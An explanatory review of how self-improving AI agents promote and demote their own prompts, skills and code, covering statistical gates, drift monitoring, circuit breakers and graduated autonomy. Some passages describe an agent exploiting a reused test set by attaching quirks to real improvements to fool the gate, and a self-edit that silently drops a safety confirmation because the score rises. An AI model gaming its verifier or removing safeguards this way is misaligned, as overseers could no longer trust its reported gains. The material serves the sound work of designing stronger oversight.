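# Promoting and demoting the parts of a self-improving AI agent: verification, drift detection and how to set the thresholds

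## How an agent's changes are promoted and demoted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model calls a tool, such as a database query or a booking system, reads the result and picks the next step. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on parts outside the model. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, list four parts of an agent: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before every task), the definitions of the tools it can call, and its skills. A skill is a stored procedure, written as code or plain instructions, that the agent can reuse. Many systems add workflows, which fix the order of the steps in advance. A component is any part that someone can replace without changing the others.

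A self-improving agent replaces its own components, usually in response to its own failures. In a simple example from Wang and Qi, an airline's agent has been cancelling bookings without asking the customer. An automated loop reads the records of those runs, identifies the pattern and adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to confirm before it cancels. A second language model evaluates and approves the edit, and the new prompt goes live without a person having written the change or necessarily read it.

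The new prompt in this story is a candidate, and the prompt it would replace is the incumbent. The judge is the verifier, meaning the test, program, model or person whose results determine whether a candidate may take effect. The gate is the rule that turns those results into a decision. Promotion means putting the candidate into use or giving a component more autonomy. Demotion means withdrawing the component, restoring its earlier version or reducing its autonomy.

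Agents can easily produce candidate changes, but most of them fail testing. In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) ran an improvement loop on an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The loop sorted the agent's failures on 50 questions by cause and had a language model write a repair for the most common cause it could address. Each repair had to pass a code check, run in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and pass tests on the original 50 questions and then on 100 held-out questions that were not used to write it. Over five runs, the model wrote 44 candidates. One failed the code check, 27 failed on the original questions, 2 failed on the held-out questions, and the other 14 went into use. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) treats the boundary between candidates and admitted skills as the most important one in the process, because a library of skills improves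 only if something filters what goes into it.

### The four states

Four states are enough to describe what happens to a component.

```
            passes tests              passes trial
candidate ----------------> on trial ---------------> in use
    ^                           |                        |
    |                           | fails trial            | drift detected
    |                           v                        v
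    +----------------------- demoted <-------------------+
       repaired or re-tested
```

Published systems divide the process into slightly different states. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) has a separate state for a candidate that has passed its tests but not yet begun its trial. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical agents, has eight states. The transitions between states matter more than the states' names, because each transition needs its own kind of evidence.

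A candidate has to pass tests before it goes to trial or touches any real work. *CoTrace* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, uses the most lenient sensible rule: adopt a candidate if it newly solves more tasks than it newly breaks. The finance-document agent in *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) faces a stricter test. A new skill has to raise accuracy on the kind of question it was written for, break none of the previously correct answers in a protected set, and stay inactive on questions outside its scope. If a candidate fails, the incumbent stays. The incumbent also stays when the tests are inconclusive, but Lonkar asks that the logs keep "inconclusive" separate from "rejected", because an inconclusive candidate may only need more testing. These rules all assume an independent verifier, which the agent under test cannot write, alter or tune itself against.

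Tests don't cover everything, so the trial gives the candidate a small amount of real work, which engineers call a canary deployment. Lonkar lists several ways to keep the trial small: a fraction of the requests, a few users, fewer tools, or a cap on spending. The candidate must not modify itself during the trial, because the version being observed would then differ from the one that passed the tests. Some systems skip the trial and replace the incumbent with any candidate that passes the tests. Others also require a person's approval. In *MOSS* (2026), an agent that rewrites its own source code, a candidate that has passed every check is promoted only after the user issues a command.

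A trial can also run for months and serve as the main evidence for promotion. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes an agent system at Microsoft that handles faults in a cloud network. A procedure for a given type of fault starts with the agent reasoning freely and a person approving every action that changes anything. The procedure can move to a mostly fixed form after at least 10 successful runs with no safety violation, if at least 90% of runs followed the same sequence of actions, no person has recently overridden it, and it passes a set of automatically generated tests. It can become ordinary code with no model in it after at least 50 successful runs in that form, further tests, and a person's review of the logic.

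Once a component is in use, the evidence comes from monitoring it for drift, a lasting change in how often it fails. Drift can occur even if the component itself has not changed. In Malik's system, a firmware update altered the format of a command's output, and a fully coded procedure could no longer read it. The system demoted the procedure to the mixed form, in which the language model could handle the new format, and promoted it again after a run of clean executions. Li notes more generally that a skill can remain valid code while the tools and tasks around it change.

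Demotion rules tend to be simple thresholds. *Reflect After Failure* (2026), which studies agents that reason about physical space, suspends a skill if fewer than 90% of its uses execute without error. It also suspends a skill if fewer than 60% of its properly checked executions lead to a correct answer, once there are enough of them to judge. In *SkillForge* (2026), a skill loses its "stable" status at a lower score than it needs to gain it. Such a gap, called hysteresis, keeps a component from switching back and forth when its score hovers near one threshold.

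The last arrow, from demoted back to candidate, requires someone to have kept the old version. *SKILL.nb* (2026) takes retired workflows out of circulation but stores them for rollback and analysis. Lonkar points out that restoring a configuration does not undo actions the agent has already taken in the outside world, such as sending a payment. A change's recoverability is how fully and quickly the change and its effects can be undone.

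### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose a company's accounts department uses a skill that matches invoices to purchase orders. When healthy, the skill fails on 2% of runs, either by picking the wrong order or by finding none. Then a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the failure rate rises to 10%. A monitor counts the skill's failures over the most recent 50 runs. That window contains one failure on average when the skill is healthy and five once it has drifted.

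The 2% and the 10% are failure rates, which can't be observed directly. They have to be estimated by counting failures in some number of runs, and that count varies by chance even when the rate stays the same. This variation is called sampling noise. A skill with a true failure rate of 10%, tested on 100 invoices, will show between 7 and 13 failures about three times in four, and fewer or more the rest of the time. Four failures in 100 could therefore come from a bad skill that failed less often than expected or a good one that failed more often, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

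Every arrow in the diagram is a decision based on counts like these, so each can go wrong in two ways. At promotion, the gate can accept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a false promotion) or reject one that is better (a missed improvement). At demotion, the rule can fire when nothing has drifted (a false alarm) or leave a drifted component in use for the whole period in question (a missed drift). If the demotion comes late, engineers measure the detection delay as the number of runs or the time since the drift began.

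These errors differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. A false promotion may show up later as wrong matches in the accounts. A missed improvement leaves no trace, because the better skill never ran. A false alarm takes a healthy skill out of use for a while. If drift is missed, the skill can keep producing wrong matches until someone checks.

Nakajima's loop produced false promotions. Its gate promoted any change that did not lower accuracy on the held-out questions. In one of the five runs, it promoted six changes, and the agent finished one percentage point above where it had started. The fifth change fixed 5 answers and broke 5, and the sixth fixed 7 and broke 6. Those differences are noise, and the changes passed because the rule did not require a gain larger than noise.

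### Why a stricter threshold is not free

The obvious remedy is a stricter gate. Suppose that the agent notices the trouble with the new invoices and writes a repair. If the repair works, the failure rate returns to 2%. If it does nothing, the rate stays at 10%. The gate runs the repaired skill on 100 test invoices and promotes it if the number of failures stays within a limit. Elementary probability gives the chance of each error, on the assumption that the runs fail independently of one another:

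| Failures allowed in 100 runs | Useless repair gets promoted | Working repair gets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 32.3% |

Tightening the limit from six failures to two nearly eliminates false promotions, but it also rejects a third of the repairs that work. The failure counts of good and bad repairs overlap, so changing the limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

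Testing on more cases makes both errors less likely. With 200 test invoices and a limit of ten failures, the chance of promoting a useless repair is 0.8% and the chance of rejecting a working one is 0.3%. Lonkar shows the same effect in a simulation of a deliberately cautious gate. With unbiased scoring, the gate accepted only 52.6% of the truly beneficial candidates when it had 5,000 test samples and 5,000 calibration samples per candidate and measure. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. Few agent developers have test sets that large, so in practice they have to trade one error against the other.

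The table is also based on the assumption that test runs are independent, which may not hold. Thirty invoices from the same supplier are likely to pass or fail together, so a hundred test runs that include them provide less information than a hundred independent ones. Lonkar gives the same warning about test cases drawn from a single user session.

Designers usually settle the trade-off by setting an error level in advance, which is the highest probability of a given error that they will accept. The customary level is 5%. For the invoice repair, a 5% level on false promotions sets the limit at four failures, because a limit of five would let through 5.8% of useless repairs. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which proposes a statistical gate for self-improving agents, applies the 5% to each candidate separately, so an agent that submits 200 useless candidates could still promote as many as ten of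 them on average. Lonkar spreads a single 5% over every candidate the agent will ever submit, and misses more improvements as a result.

Demotion involves the same trade-off as promotion, and the same arithmetic. An alarm that goes off at two failures in a window will catch drift early but will also go off often for a healthy skill. Raising the threshold to eight makes false alarms rare, but the alarm will then miss a good deal of drift.

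Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, trained the skills of a simulated robot and, at twelve points, replaced a new version with one they had deliberately damaged. Their gate compared candidate and incumbent on 30 fresh episodes each and promoted the candidate if its average score came within 10% of the incumbent's. It stopped all twelve damaged versions, but the researchers had chosen damage large enough to exceed the 10% limit. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, which is more informative. Ordinary training can also make a skill worse, so this figure is not the rate of missed improvements, and nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were real improvements.

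In a separate arm of the experiment, Qin and colleagues promoted every change and relied on demotion, restoring the previous version whenever the score fell more than 15% below its recent level. The rule raised no false alarms and caught nine of the twelve damaged versions. The three misses all occurred in a single run, where the score drops of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4% were below the 15% threshold.

### Where the safety should come from

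Most real systems have a gate, monitoring and some changes that only a person can approve; Lonkar's design has all three. Proposals differ on which of these to rely on most. ZayxShawn would rely on the gate, so that no change takes effect until a statistical test has shown, at a fixed error level, that the candidate beats the incumbent. Malik would have a component earn autonomy through a record of successful runs and lose it automatically as soon as it fails. Wang and Qi would let the agent make a change without a person only if someone has kept the old version and measured the verifier.

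## The case for a strict statistical test before promotion

The simplest and most common gate in self-improving agents is to score the candidate on a small test set and keep it if the score goes up. ZayxShawn argues that this rule promotes useless changes, because an agent may apply it hundreds of times to the same few dozen questions, and each time such a change may score higher by luck. A researcher makes the same mistake by testing many hypotheses on one dataset and reporting only those that reach significance. On this view, developers have put nearly all their effort into generating better candidates rather than deciding which to keep. ZayxShawn's remedy is to set a maximum error rate for the gate and promote a candidate only when there is enough evidence to stay within it.

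The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite will make it more useful. Such proofs are hard to get for an agent built on a language model, because the evidence about its performance comes from noisy tests. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate, which is evidence at a stated error level that the change improves a specified score. Their framework proposes and confirms changes in separate steps, and spreads a single error allowance across the whole run. They acknowledge that this guarantees less than a proof would.

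### Three ways to promote noise

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources, one of which is picking the best of several candidates. Suppose an agent writes eight repairs for the invoice-matching skill, and none makes a real difference. Each repair's score will land slightly above or below the incumbent's by chance. If the eight scores vary independently and we ignore ties, at least one will beat the incumbent 99.6% of the time. A gate that promotes the top scorer will therefore promote one of these repairs in almost every round.

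Repeated testing raises the chance of promoting a useless candidate. At a 5% error level, a gate that tests twenty useless candidates has a 64% chance of promoting at least one.

The remaining source is harder to correct. The agent writes later candidates using earlier results on the same test set. For example, some of the prompts written by Nakajima's improvement loop included clauses that fitted particular questions, such as one about counting weddings. In one early run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the questions the loop had worked from and by only 4 points on held-out ones.

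The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for the first two sources, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so twenty candidates that share a 5% allowance get 0.25% each. But it assumes that nobody had seen the test results when writing the candidates. If the agent had, the test set has already influenced the candidates it is used to evaluate.

A held-out set helps, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. Nakajima's gate compares the system's held-out accuracy with and without the candidate, leaving earlier promotions in place. In the run that promoted six changes, it used the same 100 questions for every promotion. The agent never saw those questions, but each later change built on changes already selected using them. Nakajima suggests re-testing the final system on a third set that neither stage has used. The gate's code can also require a minimum gain, such as two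 points, but the reported runs left that minimum at zero, even though variation in the model's answers alone can move the score by two to four points.

Testing each candidate on fresh questions would remove the problem. ZayxShawn points out that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new cases with known answers, so the practical question is how useful a test set can be when the gate has to reuse it.

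### Testing each change: PACE

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same questions. It counts only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which is better. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent should get at most half of the counted questions right, on average.

The gate then keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.5 each time the candidate wins a disagreement and halves it each time the candidate loses one. If the score reaches 20, the gate promotes the candidate. If the questions run out first, the incumbent stays.

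Statisticians call this running evidence an e-process. The target of 20 is 1 divided by the error level of 5%. For a useless candidate, a win is at best as likely as a loss, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a fair game that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long it goes on.

An ordinary significance test needs the number of questions fixed beforehand, because checking after every question and stopping at the first good result inflates the error rate. PACE avoids this problem, so it can check after every question and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Eight straight wins are enough to promote a candidate, or ten wins if it loses once along the way.

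At PACE's default bet, a candidate needs about 1.7 wins to make up for one loss, so its stake tends to shrink unless it wins at least 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, yet PACE would reject it about half the time, no matter how many questions it was tested on. A smaller bet would catch more such candidates but take longer to recognise large gains.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small open models (Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters), mainly on school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the system prompt. The gates reused the same 40 questions, and a separate pool of 120 was used to measure each promotion's true effect. In one test, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a known, large improvement. The keep-if-higher rule promoted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42%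 were false. PACE promoted only the one real improvement, and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. In another test, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. The keep-if-higher rule promoted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them false, while PACE promoted fewer than one.

These results are good evidence against the simple rule, but weaker evidence for the e-process in particular. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE when the planted improvement was large. The pool also has only 120 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 0.8 points and the labels on minor changes are rough. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered the score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of those points. The simple rule recovered all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

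Because PACE's 5% error limit applies to each candidate separately, ZayxShawn considered a correction across the whole run but rejected it. A fixed correction requires setting the number of tests in advance, which is impossible in an open-ended run. Corrections also use up their error allowance so fast that they miss real gains. ZayxShawn tried a procedure that adjusts the allowance during the run to limit the share of promotions that are false. At a 1% error level, it missed the planted improvement entirely, and with only 20 test questions, it recovered 41 points, compared with PACE's 58.

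Evidence supports the second reason. The first applies only to corrections that split the allowance evenly. A designer can instead give each successive test a smaller share, chosen so that the shares never total more than 5% however long the run lasts. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem takes each candidate as given and does not cover how the reused test set shaped it. ZayxShawn treats that influence as an empirical matter and reports that it caused little trouble in these experiments.

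### Testing the whole run: REUSE

Sun and colleagues try to close this gap. Their gate, REUSE, offers a stronger guarantee. There is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement, even though the gate uses the same test set throughout. The guarantee has two conditions. The test set must be drawn independently of everything that goes into development, which rules out tests the agent wrote itself. The agent must also learn nothing from the test set except which candidates the gate promoted.

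The second condition, decision-only feedback, keeps the number of possible comparisons small enough to correct for. Suppose the agent submits eight candidates in a round. The gate promotes one of them or none, so the agent learns one of nine possible outcomes. The test set can influence what the agent does next only through that outcome. Round two therefore has nine possible versions with eight candidates each, or 72 possible comparisons. Sun and colleagues correct for all the possible comparisons, including those that never happen. If the agent could see the eight scores, there would be far too many possible histories for any correction to be useful. The agent can still use separate development data without restriction.

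Each comparison is a paired sign test. The gate counts the tasks that only the candidate solves and the tasks that only the incumbent solves. It then works out how likely a fair coin, tossed once per disagreement, would be to give the candidate at least that many wins. The candidate passes if this probability falls below its share of the error budget:

```
delta(t, p) = alpha × w_t × v_p / ( C(t-1, p) × K^(p+1) )

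w_t = 1 / ( t × (t+1) )        v_p = 1 / ( (p+1) × (p+2) )
```

Here alpha is the error level for the whole run, t is the current round, p is the number of promotions so far and K is the number of candidates per round. The weights w and v spread the error budget over rounds and promotion counts. Each set of weights sums to 1 however long the run, so REUSE does not need the number of tests as an input. C(t-1, p) is the number of ways p promotions could have fallen among the earlier rounds. K appears once for each past promotion, because any of the K candidates could have won that round, and once more for the candidates in the current round. REUSE uses half of each delta for the sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the gain.

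The budget shrinks very fast, but the gain a candidate needs grows much more slowly. For large samples, Sun and colleagues approximate the smallest true gain that the gate can reliably detect as √(2 × d × ln(2/delta) / n), where n is the number of test tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. The table gives this gain for an error level of 5%, eight candidates per round and 10% disagreement.

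| Round | Promotions so far | Error budget per comparison | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 in a thousand | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 0 | 7.4 in a million | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 in 100 million | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 2 | 1.1 in 10 billion | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |

Between the first row and the last, the budget falls by a factor of about 14 million, while the detectable gain less than doubles. Even so, 4.9 points is a large gain to require. On 2,000 tasks with 200 disagreements, the candidate would have to win about 149 of the disagreements and lose 51. Many useful changes to a mature agent produce smaller gains, and the gate would reject most of them.

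The threshold has to rise somewhat, at least for the broad class of threshold rules that Sun and colleagues analyse. They construct an agent that sees only the gate's decisions and still defeats a gate whose threshold rises too slowly. The agent attaches a worthless quirk to each genuine improvement, and makes the improvement just large enough that the gate will promote the pair only if the quirk happens to fit the test set. Each promotion therefore reveals a quirk that fits. Once the agent has enough of these, it submits a candidate made only of those quirks, and the gate promotes it. The construction uses graded scores, and the result does not cover every gate with pass/fail tasks. It is also a worst case, and Sun and colleagues note that reusing benchmarks has often produced less overfitting in practice than the theory allows for.

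The lower bounds on each gain add up to a certificate for the run, a figure that the total improvement exceeds with at least 95% probability. The certificate is cautious. In the experiment described below, with 2,000 test tasks, it averaged 0.92 points, while the agents had actually gained 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the original certified a gain of 3.10 points.

Certificates can also serve as an audit record. Some designs issue one for each change they accept and count it against a fixed error budget. These designs keep the base model frozen and allow changes only to a small adapter and the surrounding versioned code. The gate can then only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces, so even a strict gate cannot make a weak model stronger.

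### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other gates on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting forest cover type from land measurements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings. The researchers ran each gate 30 times at each of two test-set sizes. They measured the true effect of every promotion on 50,000 examples that no gate had access to, and called a promotion false if it brought no gain on those examples. The table gives the results for four of the eight gates, with false promotions summed over 30 runs.

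| Gate | Promotions per run (2,000 tasks) | False promotions (2,000 tasks) | Final gain (2,000 tasks) | False promotions (10,000 tasks) | Final gain (10,000 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best of eight | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 of 243 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 of 194 | 6.90 points |
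| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 test tasks, nearly one in five promotions by the best-of-eight rule was false. The Bonferroni-style rule split a 5% error allowance across all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run, following the method of Wu and colleagues. It made no false promotions but missed most of the available improvement. REUSE also made no false promotions, and it matched the best final score. With 10,000 tasks, the differences in final gain almost disappeared, which suggests that a developer with a larger test set has less need for a sophisticated promotion rule.

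REUSE's zero false promotions out of 97 could be luck. If it had the PACE-style rule's false-promotion rate of about 2%, it would still make none in 97 promotions about 13% of the time, assuming that promotions are independent. The evidence for a lower rate is stronger with the other runs included, because Sun and colleagues counted no false promotions among 177 with the larger test set, and none among 317 more when they varied how REUSE divides its budget.

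For the PACE-style row, Sun and colleagues used a fixed-sample analogue of PACE, a conventional paired test at the 5% level on the whole test set, without the running stake or early stopping. Over 200 disagreements, a candidate with a true win rate of 60% would pass this test about nine times in ten, but would pass PACE at its default bet less than half the time. PACE itself would therefore probably have promoted fewer changes, and the experiment cannot show whether PACE's final gain would have been higher or lower.

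Besides its error formula, screening candidates on development data also contributed a lot to REUSE's good final score. Its proposer checked each draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it to the test set only when it was clearly ahead on those examples. As a result, REUSE used the test set only about four times per run, with one candidate each time, so the budget shrank slowly. By the same formula, with 10% disagreement, a fourth test that follows three promotions can still detect a gain of about 3.1 points. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test a candidate in every round, it made only 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 tasks, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. A Bonferroni rule with the same development screen might have done just as well, but they did not test that combination.

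The experiment also doesn't show that adaptive reuse of the test set does much damage. The Bonferroni-style rule corrects for picking the best of several and for repeated testing but not for adaptive reuse, yet it made no false promotions at either size. With 2,000 tasks, there was slight overfitting: the reused test set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points under the best-of-eight rule and by 0.05 under REUSE. The argument for REUSE's extra protection rests mainly on the theorem and on the possibility that an agent could exploit its tests more skilfully than a 7-billion-parameter model adjusting a classifier.

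### Whether false promotions do any harm

In the same table, the best-of-eight rule made 75 false promotions and finished at 7.04 points, while REUSE made none and finished at 7.02. A sceptic could argue that if the false promotions did no harm, a strict gate takes a lot of effort just to keep them out of the record.

On the Covertype task, however, a bad promotion did little harm and could soon be corrected. Among all the promotions that the best-of-eight rule made with 2,000 tasks, the worst lowered true accuracy by 0.89 points, and the loop had up to 200 rounds in which to find something better. Most runs also had limited room to improve, and no run under the seven gates that Sun and colleagues compared with REUSE gained more than 7.44 points.

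Losses were larger in other experiments, though the evidence is thin. In ZayxShawn's set-up with random answers, the smallest model lost 4.9 points under the keep-if-higher rule and the larger models showed no clear loss, with only three runs of each. With the planted fault, the 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 74 points under PACE and 54 under the keep-if-higher rule, where a few harmful promotions ruined some of the runs. ZayxShawn does not treat that difference in averages as established and attributes the benefit to reliability. In Nakajima's run with six promotions, held-out accuracy was 85% after one of them and 79% at the end, but the same lenient gate produced gains of 5 to 10 points in the other four runs. Final scores alone therefore give only modest support for a strict test.

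Supporters of a strict gate can reply that a score may not measure the harm a change does. For example, the airline agent's prompt tells it to confirm before it cancels a booking. If the test set measures only whether the agent completes the customer's request, removing that instruction may not change the score. A loose gate could then promote the change after a lucky test, and the loss of the safeguard would go unnoticed. Classifying forest plots involves no such safeguard, so the Covertype results can't rule out this problem.

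This reply supports the strict gate less than it first appears to. If skipping the confirmation lets the agent complete more requests, the change really does improve the test score, and PACE and REUSE would both promote it with strong evidence. ZayxShawn concedes that the gate cannot certify anything the test questions do not cover, and Sun and colleagues leave the control of safety and cost to future work. A strict statistical test protects against errors in judging whether the score improved, but protection against a score that measures the wrong thing has to come from better tests or from rules about which changes the agent may make at all.

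A strict gate reduces the number of promotions. REUSE matched the best-of-eight rule's gain with about three promotions per run instead of thirteen. The agent may not have changed much less overall, because REUSE's proposer worked on a draft and each promotion could contain several edits. But three promotions are easier for a person or a separate safety test to inspect than thirteen. Easier inspection is a better argument for the strict gate than the claim that false promotions ruin performance.

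### Gains that hide losses

An average score can also rise while the agent gets worse at tasks it used to handle. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for such a trade to be safe, the gains on tasks the agent now fails must outweigh the largest possible losses on tasks it now handles. A harness is everything around the language model: prompts, code, tools and the logic that connects them.

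Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks, and the gate allows an average change of 2 points on the 80% it handles. In the worst case, that change lowers the overall score by 1.6 points, so repairs to the failed tasks must add more than 1.6 points. Two-Gate validation, proposed by Cai and colleagues, estimates both quantities on test tasks. It promotes the candidate only if the gain is large enough, the change on previously solved tasks is small enough, and the net gain stays positive after allowing for measurement error.

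They also prove that if the error probabilities of the individual steps add up to no more than 5%, then with at least 95% probability the agent's total improvement over a whole run is at least the sum of the gains that the gate guaranteed at each promotion. This holds even if the steps are not independent of one another. Unlike REUSE, the method requires new reference data after each promotion. This means more testing, but it avoids the problem of a test set becoming less reliable with repeated use.

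The theory also implies a performance ceiling above which the gate rejects every change, including real improvements. Suppose the tolerance is still 2 points and measurement error adds another 3. An agent that fails on only 4% of tasks can gain at most 4 points, but the gate requires about 4.9. Cai and colleagues therefore offer an alternative rule that uses evidence of the candidate's own losses instead of assuming the largest loss allowed, so the gate can confirm improvements beyond the original ceiling. More testing also raises the ceiling, but as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink and confirming them reliably can take more and more testing.

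## The case for promotion on a track record and automatic demotion

A gate can test a candidate only on cases that someone has already collected. Malik's network procedure had passed its tests before a firmware update changed the output it had to read. Supporters of promotion on a track record argue that no test set can cover every such change. They would give a new component little autonomy, increase it while the component does well on real work, and withdraw it automatically when performance declines.

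*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of an agent that trades on financial markets. Its owners test it in ordinary conditions and let it trade on its own. A severe disruption then makes prices far more volatile than in the tests. The agent has not changed, but the evidence for trusting it no longer applies. Shajari would reduce its autonomy, perhaps by limiting it to smaller positions or requiring a person to approve its trades, and restore it when new evidence justifies that.

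Demotion also has to apply to actions that are already approved. An order may be waiting in a queue when the system cuts the agent's trading limit, and software that checked permission only once would still execute it. Shajari gives each approval a version number and rejects the order if the agent's authority has changed by the time the order would take effect. Shajari has tried this only with a simulated broker.

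More testing can reduce the surprises. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a type of failure not yet seen in testing. A developer can check the limit after every test and stop when it is low enough, without weakening the guarantee. But the calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble those the agent will meet in use, or differ from them in a known way, so it can't cover an unexpected firmware update.

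Several other designs take the track-record approach. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn autonomy separately for each class of task and lose it automatically if, for example, a model upgrade makes their results worse. In *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon Web Services (AWS), every new agent starts at the lowest of four levels, however well it did in testing. An agent moves up if its score stays high enough over its last 50 actions, and moves down as soon as its safety score falls below a minimum. The rule is stricter for promotion because keeping a bad component in use usually does more harm than suspending a good one. AWS offers the design as a template and reports no results from it.

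### Progressive crystallization

Malik's progressive crystallization does have production results. An agent usually discards what it has worked out, so when the same network fault recurs, it repeats the reasoning at further cost and may reach a worse answer. Malik's system instead records a successful investigation and, as evidence accumulates, turns it into a procedure that relies less and less on the language model. In the table, tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines what a run costs.

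| Form | How it runs | Tokens per run | Evidence needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | The agent investigates freely within set limits, and a person approves every action that changes anything | 10,000 to 50,000 | None; every new kind of fault starts here |
| Hybrid | The steps are fixed, and the model only interprets, classifies or summarises | 1,000 to 5,000 | At least 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, a pass on all automatically generated tests, and no recent override by a person |
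| Deterministic | Ordinary code, with no model | None | At least 50 successful hybrid runs, at least 99% consistency in the model's classifications, a rule that covers every variation in the inputs so far, a pass on the full test suite without the model, and a person's review of the logic |

The system builds each procedure from the records of successful runs. It extracts the sequence of tool calls and the conditions that determined which branch the agent took, and it replaces details such as device names with parameters. If the model classified a step the same way every time, a fixed rule replaces the model call. If the model's reasoning varied but the outcome did not, the step keeps a model call with a narrow prompt. The resulting autonomy applies only to that procedure and type of action, so installing a more capable model does not extend it.

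Promotion in this system reduces the model's discretion as well as the need for human approval. Malik argues that promotion never makes a procedure less safe, because fixed code behaves the same way every time and engineers can check it before it runs. Demotion returns some discretion to the model. A circuit breaker automatically demotes a procedure after an execution failure, a safety violation or a failed test. In the firmware case, the breaker returned the procedure to the hybrid form. The procedure later went back to fixed code, though Malik does not say whether this required another 50 runs and another review.

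The breaker worked because the code failed outright. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have kept running on the wrong values. Tests generated from earlier runs would still have passed, because they contain the old format. The system could then have detected the problem only through its effects on the network.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how the underlying platform looks for such effects. After each repair, a separate agent checks the health of the affected devices, monitors them for a set period and reverses the change if the check fails. The platform also has a circuit breaker for each category of incident. If the failure rate in one category exceeds a threshold within a set time window, the agent loses autonomy in that category only. If failures rise across all categories, a global breaker can restrict the whole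 system to making suggestions, which people then carry out. The breakers can also trip by chance, and how often they do depends on the time window.

At launch, nearly every run was agent-led. Eight months later, about 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% were hybrid and 25% were agent-led. The agent's cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled. The change in mix is enough to explain the saving, because a hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent-led one, so the new mix needs about 28% of the original tokens per incident.

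The evidence on safety is weaker. Malik reports that the platform handles over 90% of common incident categories without a person and makes an unnecessary repair in fewer than 5% of cases, and that these errors have had no visible effect on customers. But the results come from one organisation, and Malik had no comparison system that ran without promotions. The incidents and the models may also have changed over the eight months. Malik gives no count of demotions, false alarms or premature promotions. The results show that fixed code can take over a large share of the work, but not how reliably the circuit breaker catches drift.

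### The Digital Apprentice

Malik's criteria call for human review only at the step to fixed code. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires a person to authorise every promotion, but demotion is automatic. The apprentice is an agent that learns how a particular professional works, and its level of autonomy can differ for each skill. It first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then prepares work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

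A person can move the apprentice from observing to drafting without any test of its record. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window that the person had to correct:

```
promote only if
    correction rate now < correction rate three windows earlier
    and correction rate now ≤ a fixed limit
    and enough outputs pass an automatic quality score (if there is one)
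    and a person has authorised the promotion
```

The windows do not overlap, so each comparison uses fresh outputs. A skill drops a level automatically if its correction rate rises above a separate limit, or if the incoming work looks too different from what the agent has seen before. To regain the level, it must meet every condition again and receive a new authorisation.

The requirement to improve is a weak test. If a skill's true correction rate is constant, its measured rate will still be lower in the current window than in the earlier one a little less than half the time, by chance. A skill that needed no corrections three windows ago can't meet the requirement, because its rate can't fall below zero. The decision therefore depends mainly on the fixed limit, the quality score if there is one, and the person's judgement.

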